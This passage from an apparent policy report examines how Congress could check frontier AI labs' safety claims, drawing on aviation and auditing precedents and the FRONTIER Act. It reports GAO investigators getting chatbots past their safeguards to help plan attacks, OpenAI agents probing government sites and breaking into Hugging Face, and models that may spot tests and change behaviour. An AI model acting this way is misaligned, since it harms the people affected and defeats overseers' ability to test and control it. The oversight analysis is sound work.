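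| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony about possible violations of state law | Complaints, settlements and testimony |

### CAISI

The Commerce Department set up CAISI on its own authority, so it could probably close the institute without Congress too. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump rescinded that order soon after he returned to office (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but the department kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

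CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has legal authority to research measurement methods and develop voluntary standards. That authority lets CAISI test a model that a lab offers, but not require a lab to provide one.

For 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the new institute. OpenAI would spend that much in less than three weeks on its search of old records for incidents. The full $10 million would pay for about 40 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing. The British government gave the forerunner of UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. A committee that wants to know whether CAISI can keep up should ask how many of its staff can test a frontier model themselves, because the headcount includes people who write standards and manage agreements.

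Because Commerce created CAISI, no founding statute specified what it must report to Congress. Congress can add reporting duties to the annual spending laws. It could require a quarterly report that lists each model CAISI tested, when the lab provided it, what access the lab refused, and whether the lab changed anything as a result of the testing. Such a report would have shown whether CAISI tested GPT-6 Astra. Labs might cooperate less if they expected Congress to read about their refusals, but a lab would gain little by withdrawing altogether, because its withdrawal would also appear in the report.

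The duty should be in the text of the law, because agencies can ignore instructions that appear only in the accompanying committee report. Agencies may not spend even the money that the text provides. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House science committee, accuses agencies of withholding funds that Congress told them to spend, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She wants "more prescriptive" spending language.

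Congress also lacks basic information about how the government reviews new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which labs can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. In September the framework was still unpublished, although the White House had described it to a handful of companies. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that a nonprofit had sued to obtain it. A committee could demand the document from the agencies and read any sensitive parts in private. Without it, Congress cannot judge whether a review was thorough or whether the government followed its own process.

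### The FTC's special reports

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. These reports are written answers to the FTC's questions about a company's business, conduct and management, and the FTC can ask for documents as well. It doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being violated. If a company refuses to comply with an FTC order, the government can seek fines and a court order.

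The commission has already used this power on AI companies. In January 2024 it sent orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

Special reports would suit questions about safety procedures because the FTC can ask every lab the same things. For example, it could ask how many training runs in the past six months began before they were approved. A committee could ask too, but it would have to negotiate with each lab separately. The FTC would still have to define "training run" the same way for all the labs.

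On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe into the dangers that technology from Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs poses to consumers. Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, but did not specify which legal power the FTC was using. This matters to Congress because a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act often ends in a public report, while an enforcement investigation is confidential and can end without any public explanation.

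A committee doesn't have to wait for an FTC investigation to end before seeking information about it. The FTC Act restricts what the commission can publish about companies' secrets, but those restrictions don't prevent disclosure to a congressional committee. The FTC only has to notify the company that supplied the material. In practice, agencies resist sharing files from open cases because a leak could harm the investigation. A chair could reasonably start by asking which companies received demands, which subjects the demands cover and when the answers are due.

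If a lab tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and then doesn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It would then be checking whether the lab follows its own procedures. But a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally is harder to present as a consumer problem. The commission's priorities also depend on the president. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and a House or Senate committee can't make the remaining commissioners pursue a case.

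### What the GAO can examine

The GAO, Congress's audit office, has a broad right to see federal agencies' records, except for some intelligence and law enforcement material, and it can sue an agency that refuses. It has no general right to inspect private companies.

Government contractors are a partial exception. Many contracts let the GAO examine records that directly relate to the work, and defence agreements for prototypes usually have a similar clause if they are worth more than $5 million. But the Supreme Court read these rights narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). The GAO wanted a drug company's records to find out whether the government had paid fair prices, and the Court refused it access to records of research, marketing and administrative costs. A lab with a Pentagon contract could argue on similar grounds that the GAO has no right to examine its approvals of ordinary training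 runs.

The GAO can also test AI products using the same access as any customer. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, found that all four initially resisted but then provided information that could help someone plan an attack. The investigators used common techniques to get around the safeguards and needed less than 12 hours on each product. The companies didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't prepare for them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO didn't need the companies' consent to run the tests or their approval to publish the results.

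According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare products. Investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, so a less experienced person might have got less from the same answers. The labs were selling newer models by the time the report came out. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 responses and said that the model generally refused more of them, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this.

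Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. The companies' internal logs would probably show which it was. Investigators who test covertly can find that a safeguard failed, but they can't tell whether the company's staff noticed.

The GAO's position inside government would let it carry out at least four useful audits without any new law:

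- **CAISI's work with labs.** The GAO could compare what CAISI requested with what it received, and check whether anyone followed up on its findings.
- **The review of new models.** It could read the unpublished framework and check how long each agency had with each model.
- **Agencies as customers.** It could find out whether the Pentagon or any other buyer checked a lab's safety claims before signing a contract.
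- **Agencies as victims.** When OpenAI's agents probed US government sites in the summer of 2026, the agencies may have recorded the activity, and they should know when OpenAI told them about it.

The last of these could provide some of the dates missing from the public record of incidents, even without OpenAI's cooperation. Inspecting a lab's own approvals and test logs would still need the lab's agreement or a new law.

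Members of the minority can also use the GAO, which gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from its chair. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, requested the covert tests while Republicans controlled the Senate. She is the incoming chair of the Senate homeland security committee and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks, MeriTalk reports. At that hearing she could ask the four companies for the logs of the GAO's conversations, which would show what their monitoring detected at the time.

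### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can investigate a company for possible violations of state law, and can usually issue subpoenas and ask courts to enforce them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. His office announced on 1 October that it had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Separately, a group of attorneys general from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, has asked OpenAI for information about the breach, according to Reuters. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, is leading the group.

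California's inquiry may matter more than the FTC's for checking safety procedures, since Bonta can seek penalties under SB 53 if a lab doesn't follow its published framework. That gives him a reason to request approvals and test records, which the FTC might consider peripheral.

The future of the Iowa inquiry is less certain. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Texas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new officials can continue, redirect or drop their Republican predecessors' work.

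Congress can't order a state to share files from an open investigation, and state law often restricts what investigators may disclose. A committee can instead ask the lab for copies of everything it has given to California. The lab would have trouble calling the request burdensome, because it has already found and sorted the documents. Congress can also use records that become public when a case ends. Settlements of the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal records public, and lawmakers and researchers used them for decades. But those lawsuits took years, and a state that settles early may agree to keep the evidence confidential.

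### The dispute over a new committee

Many committees deal with AI in their work, so each sees only part of a lab. In late September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea became part of the contest for Senate leadership on 19 November, when Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for their plans. Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology and complement existing committees.

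A select committee belongs to one chamber and has whatever powers that chamber gives it. Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both the House and the Senate. He said it would not take over existing committees' legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

Many people who already have power over AI policy were unenthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders didn't immediately endorse the idea, WFTV reported. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report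 that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position.

The chairs' objection is partly about their own influence, but a new committee could also cause problems. A lab might receive overlapping requests and play the committees off against each other, or a chair might neglect AI because someone else was now responsible for it. Cruz's argument is much weaker against a committee that only investigates and leaves legislation to other committees. The House select committee on competition with China works this way, and it helped lead the questioning of Nvidia's CEO in December.

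The choice between a select and a joint committee would also affect how subpoenas could be enforced. A federal law lets the Senate sue a company that defies a subpoena from the Senate or one of its committees. A Senate select committee clearly qualifies, but it's doubtful that a joint committee does. Senators could filibuster the creation of a select committee, though, and Democrats will hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

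The House already has a less powerful alternative, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched on 19 November. Seven of its other 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members after serious incidents (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*). As a voluntary group, it can't compel anyone to attend. But Lofgren, a founding member, will be able to pursue an unanswered question through her own committee from January.

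### Nuclear energy, intelligence and closed oversight

According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), Hickenlooper would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Congress oversaw nuclear technology for three decades through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to the floor. Its members served for years, saw secret information and had expert staff, so the AEC couldn't easily mislead them about technical matters.

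The duty to inform didn't always work. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident that it could operate there without danger to the public. Congress learned of the report from an AEC commissioner. The AEC resisted making it public and approved construction anyway. The following year, Congress required the AEC to publish its safety advisers' reports on reactor applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

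The committee gained detailed knowledge, but it also became one of the nuclear industry's main supporters. It controlled nearly all nuclear legislation and did much of its work in secret, so sceptics elsewhere in Congress had little chance to challenge it. Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI would also be tempted to support the industry it oversaw, since its members would gain importance as the industry grew. Van Hollen's promise to leave legislation with existing committees would reduce that risk.

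The intelligence committees were created in the same decade, after investigations revealed abuses by the CIA and other agencies. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones and significant failures. When the House committee was left out of the Nvidia interviews, Jim Himes argued that its regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask the questions, Hendrix and Jackson report. The committee's chair, Rick Crawford, replied that classified material could come out in the unclassified sessions. Republicans said the committee would hold a classified session, but a Democratic spokesperson said that Crawford had not formally requested one, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

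Regular briefings also depend on what an agency decides to disclose. The CIA began its secret detention and interrogation programme in 2002 but didn't brief the full Senate committee until September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed it. The committee's staff later examined more than six million pages of records and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information, a finding the agency partly disputed. The investigation shows how much patient staff can find when they have access to records, but it came years too late to prevent the abuses.

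In both cases, the government ran the activity and had the duty to inform. A similar duty for AI would probably fall on an agency such as CAISI, which can pass on only what the labs tell it. Congress would have to give the agency a legal right to the information or put the duty on the labs directly.

In 2023 Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives among the guests. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object that the Senate published no comprehensive record, and argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills. Their claim about the bills is hard to prove, and Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning negotiations. But without such a record, nobody can hold executives to assurances they gave in those meetings. A committee could avoid this problem by closing only the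 parts of a session that deal with attack methods or trade secrets, and then publishing an edited transcript.

### Technical staff

In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on a new surveillance programme. Afterwards he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and the rules barred him from consulting staff. Members of Congress who receive a lab's confidential safety report without expert help would be in much the same position. The problem is growing because newer models do more work on their own and reveal less about their reasoning, Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

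Congress created its own scientific advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. The OTA produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. By the end it had around 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. The new Republican majority defunded it in 1995. Critics found it slow, and some Republicans thought it leaned to the left.

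Van Hollen wants to re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), independent of the executive branch, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it would mainly need to fund the office again. But OTA reports often took more than a year, and a lab can release several models in that time. A revived OTA could explain which safety tests deserve trust, but it would be less suited to checking a particular release unless it also had staff for quick work.

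The GAO has filled part of the gap with its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which it formed in 2019. The team grew to more than 100 people within a few years and covers subjects from vaccines to quantum computing. In 2021 the GAO published a framework for auditing AI systems, with questions about data, performance, monitoring and governance. Expanding the team would be faster than starting a new office, because it already has auditors, secure facilities and a right to agency records. But the GAO's budget is still a political target, and in 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting it by nearly half.

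Committees also need their own specialists, since the GAO can't suggest questions to a chair during an interview. Ten engineers at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million a year. They could tell whether a list of training runs came straight from a lab's computing system or had been edited first. Congress would struggle to match the labs' salaries, and the people it hired might own shares in a lab or hope to work for one later. It could require them to sell the shares and, for a year or two after they left, bar them from working for a lab they had investigated, though each restriction would make hiring harder.

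## How Congress dealt with self-certification in aviation and auditing

Congress investigated aircraft manufacturing after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and corporate accounting after the energy trader Enron collapsed. In these industries, companies certified their own products or paid the people who checked them. In both cases, committees obtained internal records that outsiders had never seen, and Congress then changed the law.

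### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the work. It used to appoint these people individually, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it introduced a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let an experienced manufacturer appoint and manage them itself.

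According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who decided on the FAA's behalf whether its designs met the rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

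The FAA meant to delegate routine work and review new or safety-critical features itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

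### What the committee obtained

The House committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash and published its final report 18 months later. It held five hearings, sent 12 letters requesting records, conducted about two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, nearly 550,000 of them from Boeing. The committee's tally of its work includes no subpoenas, although it could have issued them.

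| Date | What Boeing's staff knew or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes four seconds | At least four authorized representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
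| December 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS, and hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA |

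An outside pilot who flew the finished aircraft might have discovered that MCAS was dangerous, but would not have learned that Boeing had recorded the danger in 2012. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing the documents containing the test result, and that it had no duty to share them.

Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. If the FAA had required simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on the airline's firm orders alone.

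The records also helped the committee test what witnesses told it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said in an interview that he couldn't recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes. Boeing's files included a January 2019 email exchange in which he and a Boeing executive arranged a call about Lion Air, though the committee couldn't establish whether the call took place. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the more powerful version of MCAS. He told committee staff that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. Investigators who find a signed approval for an AI training run would likewise have to ask whether the person who signed it understood what they were approving.

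The 550,000 pages from Boeing didn't cover everything. A whistleblower provided a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA's records arrived slowly, and after 17 months the Department of Transportation still wouldn't say which searches it had completed. A committee investigating AI may similarly get more from a lab than from the administration.

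The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so a sceptical reader might discount some of its language. But an international panel of aviation experts and the Transportation Department's inspector general also reported weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw delegated work.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed MCAS and found in a draft report that Boeing had not broken the agency's rules. The committee concluded that the rules were inadequate, since two compliant aircraft had crashed. An auditor who checked only for compliance would probably have passed MCAS too.

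### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. Delegation survived, as Flying (2021) reported, but the FAA gained more control over it. Several provisions respond directly to what the committee found:

- The FAA approves each representative itself and appoints safety advisers to communicate with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.
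- Supervisors break the law if they interfere with a representative's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that interference includes undue pressure and assigning unrelated tasks.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA how systems such as MCAS work and how they can fail.
- Manufacturers must run safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks.

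On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secured it. They had not recorded the removal, so inspectors did not know to check the bolts.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the way staff removed parts.

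The accident is only partial evidence against the 2020 law. Most of the law concerned design approval, and the accident was caused by a manufacturing fault in a sound design. However, a good safety management system should have caught a recurring failure to record removed parts. The law required manufacturers to have these systems, but the FAA didn't issue the necessary rule until April 2024, three months after the accident, and gave manufacturers until 2027 to comply. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which the NTSB judged inadequate.

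Later checks found wider problems. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits in a six-week FAA review of MAX production. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The NTSB said in June 2025 that Boeing and the FAA had both improved since the accident but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

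### Enron and the auditors it paid

Investors in public companies depend on audited accounts, and each company pays its own auditor. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and Andersen approved the accounts. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

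When Enron collapsed, accounting firms mostly regulated themselves, partly by reviewing one another. Around that time, Deloitte gave a clean review to the quality controls at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

As with Boeing, congressional investigators found that insiders had warned of problems. In January 2002 the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a memo that Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, had sent to the company's chairman five months earlier. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". The committee also obtained an Andersen email about a February 2001 meeting where partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, which they did, and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

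Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it makes independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and dismissing the auditor. It also requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. The company still pays its auditor, but a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditor's work. Compulsory fees, mainly on public companies, fund the board, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects for money.

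### What the PCAOB's inspectors find

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some completed audits, read the files and question the auditors. They then count the audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Year of inspection | Share of inspected audits with such a deficiency |
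|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The four largest American firms did better, with a combined rate of 20% in 2024, down from 26% the year before.

A company's accounts can be right even when its audit was deficient, because the auditor may have skipped a check that would have found nothing. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so its figures don't represent all audits. Even so, a deficiency rate of 39% more than two decades after the reform suggests that readers should treat a signed opinion with some caution. It also shows why someone should inspect the auditors. Before the PCAOB existed, the public had no comparable figures, only peer reviews like the one Andersen passed.

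There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect these auditors and others didn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

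Firms have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because staff had used leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect to revise the files for those audits. Some of the information came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG. AI auditors would face the same risk if a lab knew in advance which training runs they would check.

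The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong incentive to act, but investors may never learn how serious the problems were. Labs would probably ask for a similar arrangement.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aircraft inspectors and financial auditors can measure what they find against detailed standards. Under FAA guidance, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Accountants have thousands of pages of rules. AI has no standards this settled, as OpenAI's difficulty in choosing its biological cut-offs shows.

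Aviation and accounting regulators also have legal access. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and an audit firm must cooperate with the PCAOB if it wants to keep auditing public companies. CAISI has no comparable powers over AI labs.

The difference in failure records may be the hardest to overcome. American airlines operate more than 10 million flights a year, and investigators have studied accidents for decades. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA used such data to estimate that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A regulator could not make a comparable estimate of how often AI agents might break out of tests, because labs have disclosed few cases and the next model may behave differently. An AI model, unlike an aircraft, may also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

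These are good reasons to doubt that a government body could soon certify a frontier model as safe the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. Senator John Hickenlooper's proposal to regulate frontier models like airplanes would have this problem if he meant it literally.

### Why the comparison may still be useful

Supporters of outside AI audits can reply that a lack of industry standards did not cause the failures at Boeing and Enron. People inside both companies had recognised the danger, but the information didn't reach the right outsiders, or the people who should have acted on it had a financial reason not to. In December 2018, the FAA already had its estimate of 15 more crashes, but it let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash. Better science would not have solved these problems. Labs have similar conflicts of interest, and warnings also failed to reach the right people at OpenAI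 before the Hugging Face breach.

Supporters can also point out that neither industry had settled standards when outside checking began. The US government certified its first aircraft type in 1927, when engineers understood far less than they do now about why planes crashed. American law required audits of many public companies from the 1930s, before the profession had agreed on basic procedures. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of assets that didn't exist, including stock in imaginary warehouses. Its auditors hadn't visited the warehouses because auditors didn't usually do so. The profession then made physical checks of stock a standard part of an audit. AI auditors could improve their methods in the same way, although McKesson's investors had relied on the weaker audits for years.

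The third difference, legal access, depends on Congress. Regulators can inspect aircraft factories and auditors' files because laws let them. When China prevented the PCAOB from inspecting auditors there, Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those auditors' clients from American stock exchanges. China allowed the inspections in 2022, and the inspectors found deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reported on.

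The two precedents therefore support independent checks on whether labs follow their procedures and report what they know. They are much less useful for judging whether those procedures would prevent a disaster.

### Acting before or after a failure

In both industries, Congress acted after a disaster, although it had been warned. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's delegation system in 2011 and 2015. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its staff argued that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. The New York Times later reported that Congress had instead made it harder for the FAA to handle approvals itself, through a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash.

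Something similar happened in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. Accounting firms and members of Congress objected, and the SEC settled for a weaker rule. Two years later Congress wrote much of his original proposal into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Enron's bankruptcy had not secured a strong bill. The Senate passed one 97–0 only after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated $3.8 billion in expenses.

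Reform also takes time after a law passes. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and the PCAOB started inspecting auditors the following year. The aviation law passed 21 months after the second crash, and some of its requirements will not take effect until more than six years after that. One likely reason is that Sarbanes-Oxley created a body with its own funding and a single job, whereas the aviation law gave more work to an agency that was already short of staff. If AI oversight moved at the aviation law's pace, a law passed in 2027 might not fully apply until 2033. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in about ten months.

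Waiting for a disaster could also do more harm in AI than in aviation. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but if someone stole a dangerous model's weights and copied them, no regulator could take the copies out of use. Investigators would also need records from before the disaster, which a lab may not have kept.

One reasonable argument for waiting is that Congress might write poor rules for a technology it doesn't yet understand. Sarbanes-Oxley's checks on companies' financial controls cost far more than the SEC had expected, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for auditing those controls with a less burdensome one. The risk of writing poor rules is a good reason to leave technical thresholds out of a statute and let an agency set and revise them. It is a weaker reason to delay rules on keeping records, reporting incidents and giving inspectors access,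 because those would be useful under almost any later standard.

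## Bills and laws that would require outside checks

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed bill in Congress on records, incident reports and access for inspectors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far. In early September, the bill had six sponsors, three from each party, and was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

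The bill will lapse in January unless it passes first, which seems unlikely. Later versions will probably start from its text, so the details still matter.

### Which labs the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places more duties on companies that earn and spend more.

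| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
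| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should all be in the top tier. However, a company has to meet both financial tests, so a lab that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Such a lab is fairly plausible, since Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

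The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Compliance audits and licensed verifiers

Each year, an outside auditor would report whether the lab had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material deviations and sign the report. The auditor would have access to whatever records, systems and staff the job reasonably required, although the lab could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read files on its premises. The lab would choose and pay the auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the findings, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

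But the lab would still write the framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. The lab could also change the framework at any time, as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

The largest labs would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the department. An IVO would judge whether the lab's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the lab uses only internally. It would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would have to disclose any material limit on what it could examine.

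The IVO would send each report to the lab and the government at the same time. This would be an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's legal staff had to approve before publication. The lab would then have 14 days to describe its plan to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. If new information undermined a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days.

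The standard the IVO would apply is harder to use. A lab's safeguards are acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. It would pass if the chance of disaster was below 1%:

$100 billion > *p* × $10 trillion, so *p* < 0.01

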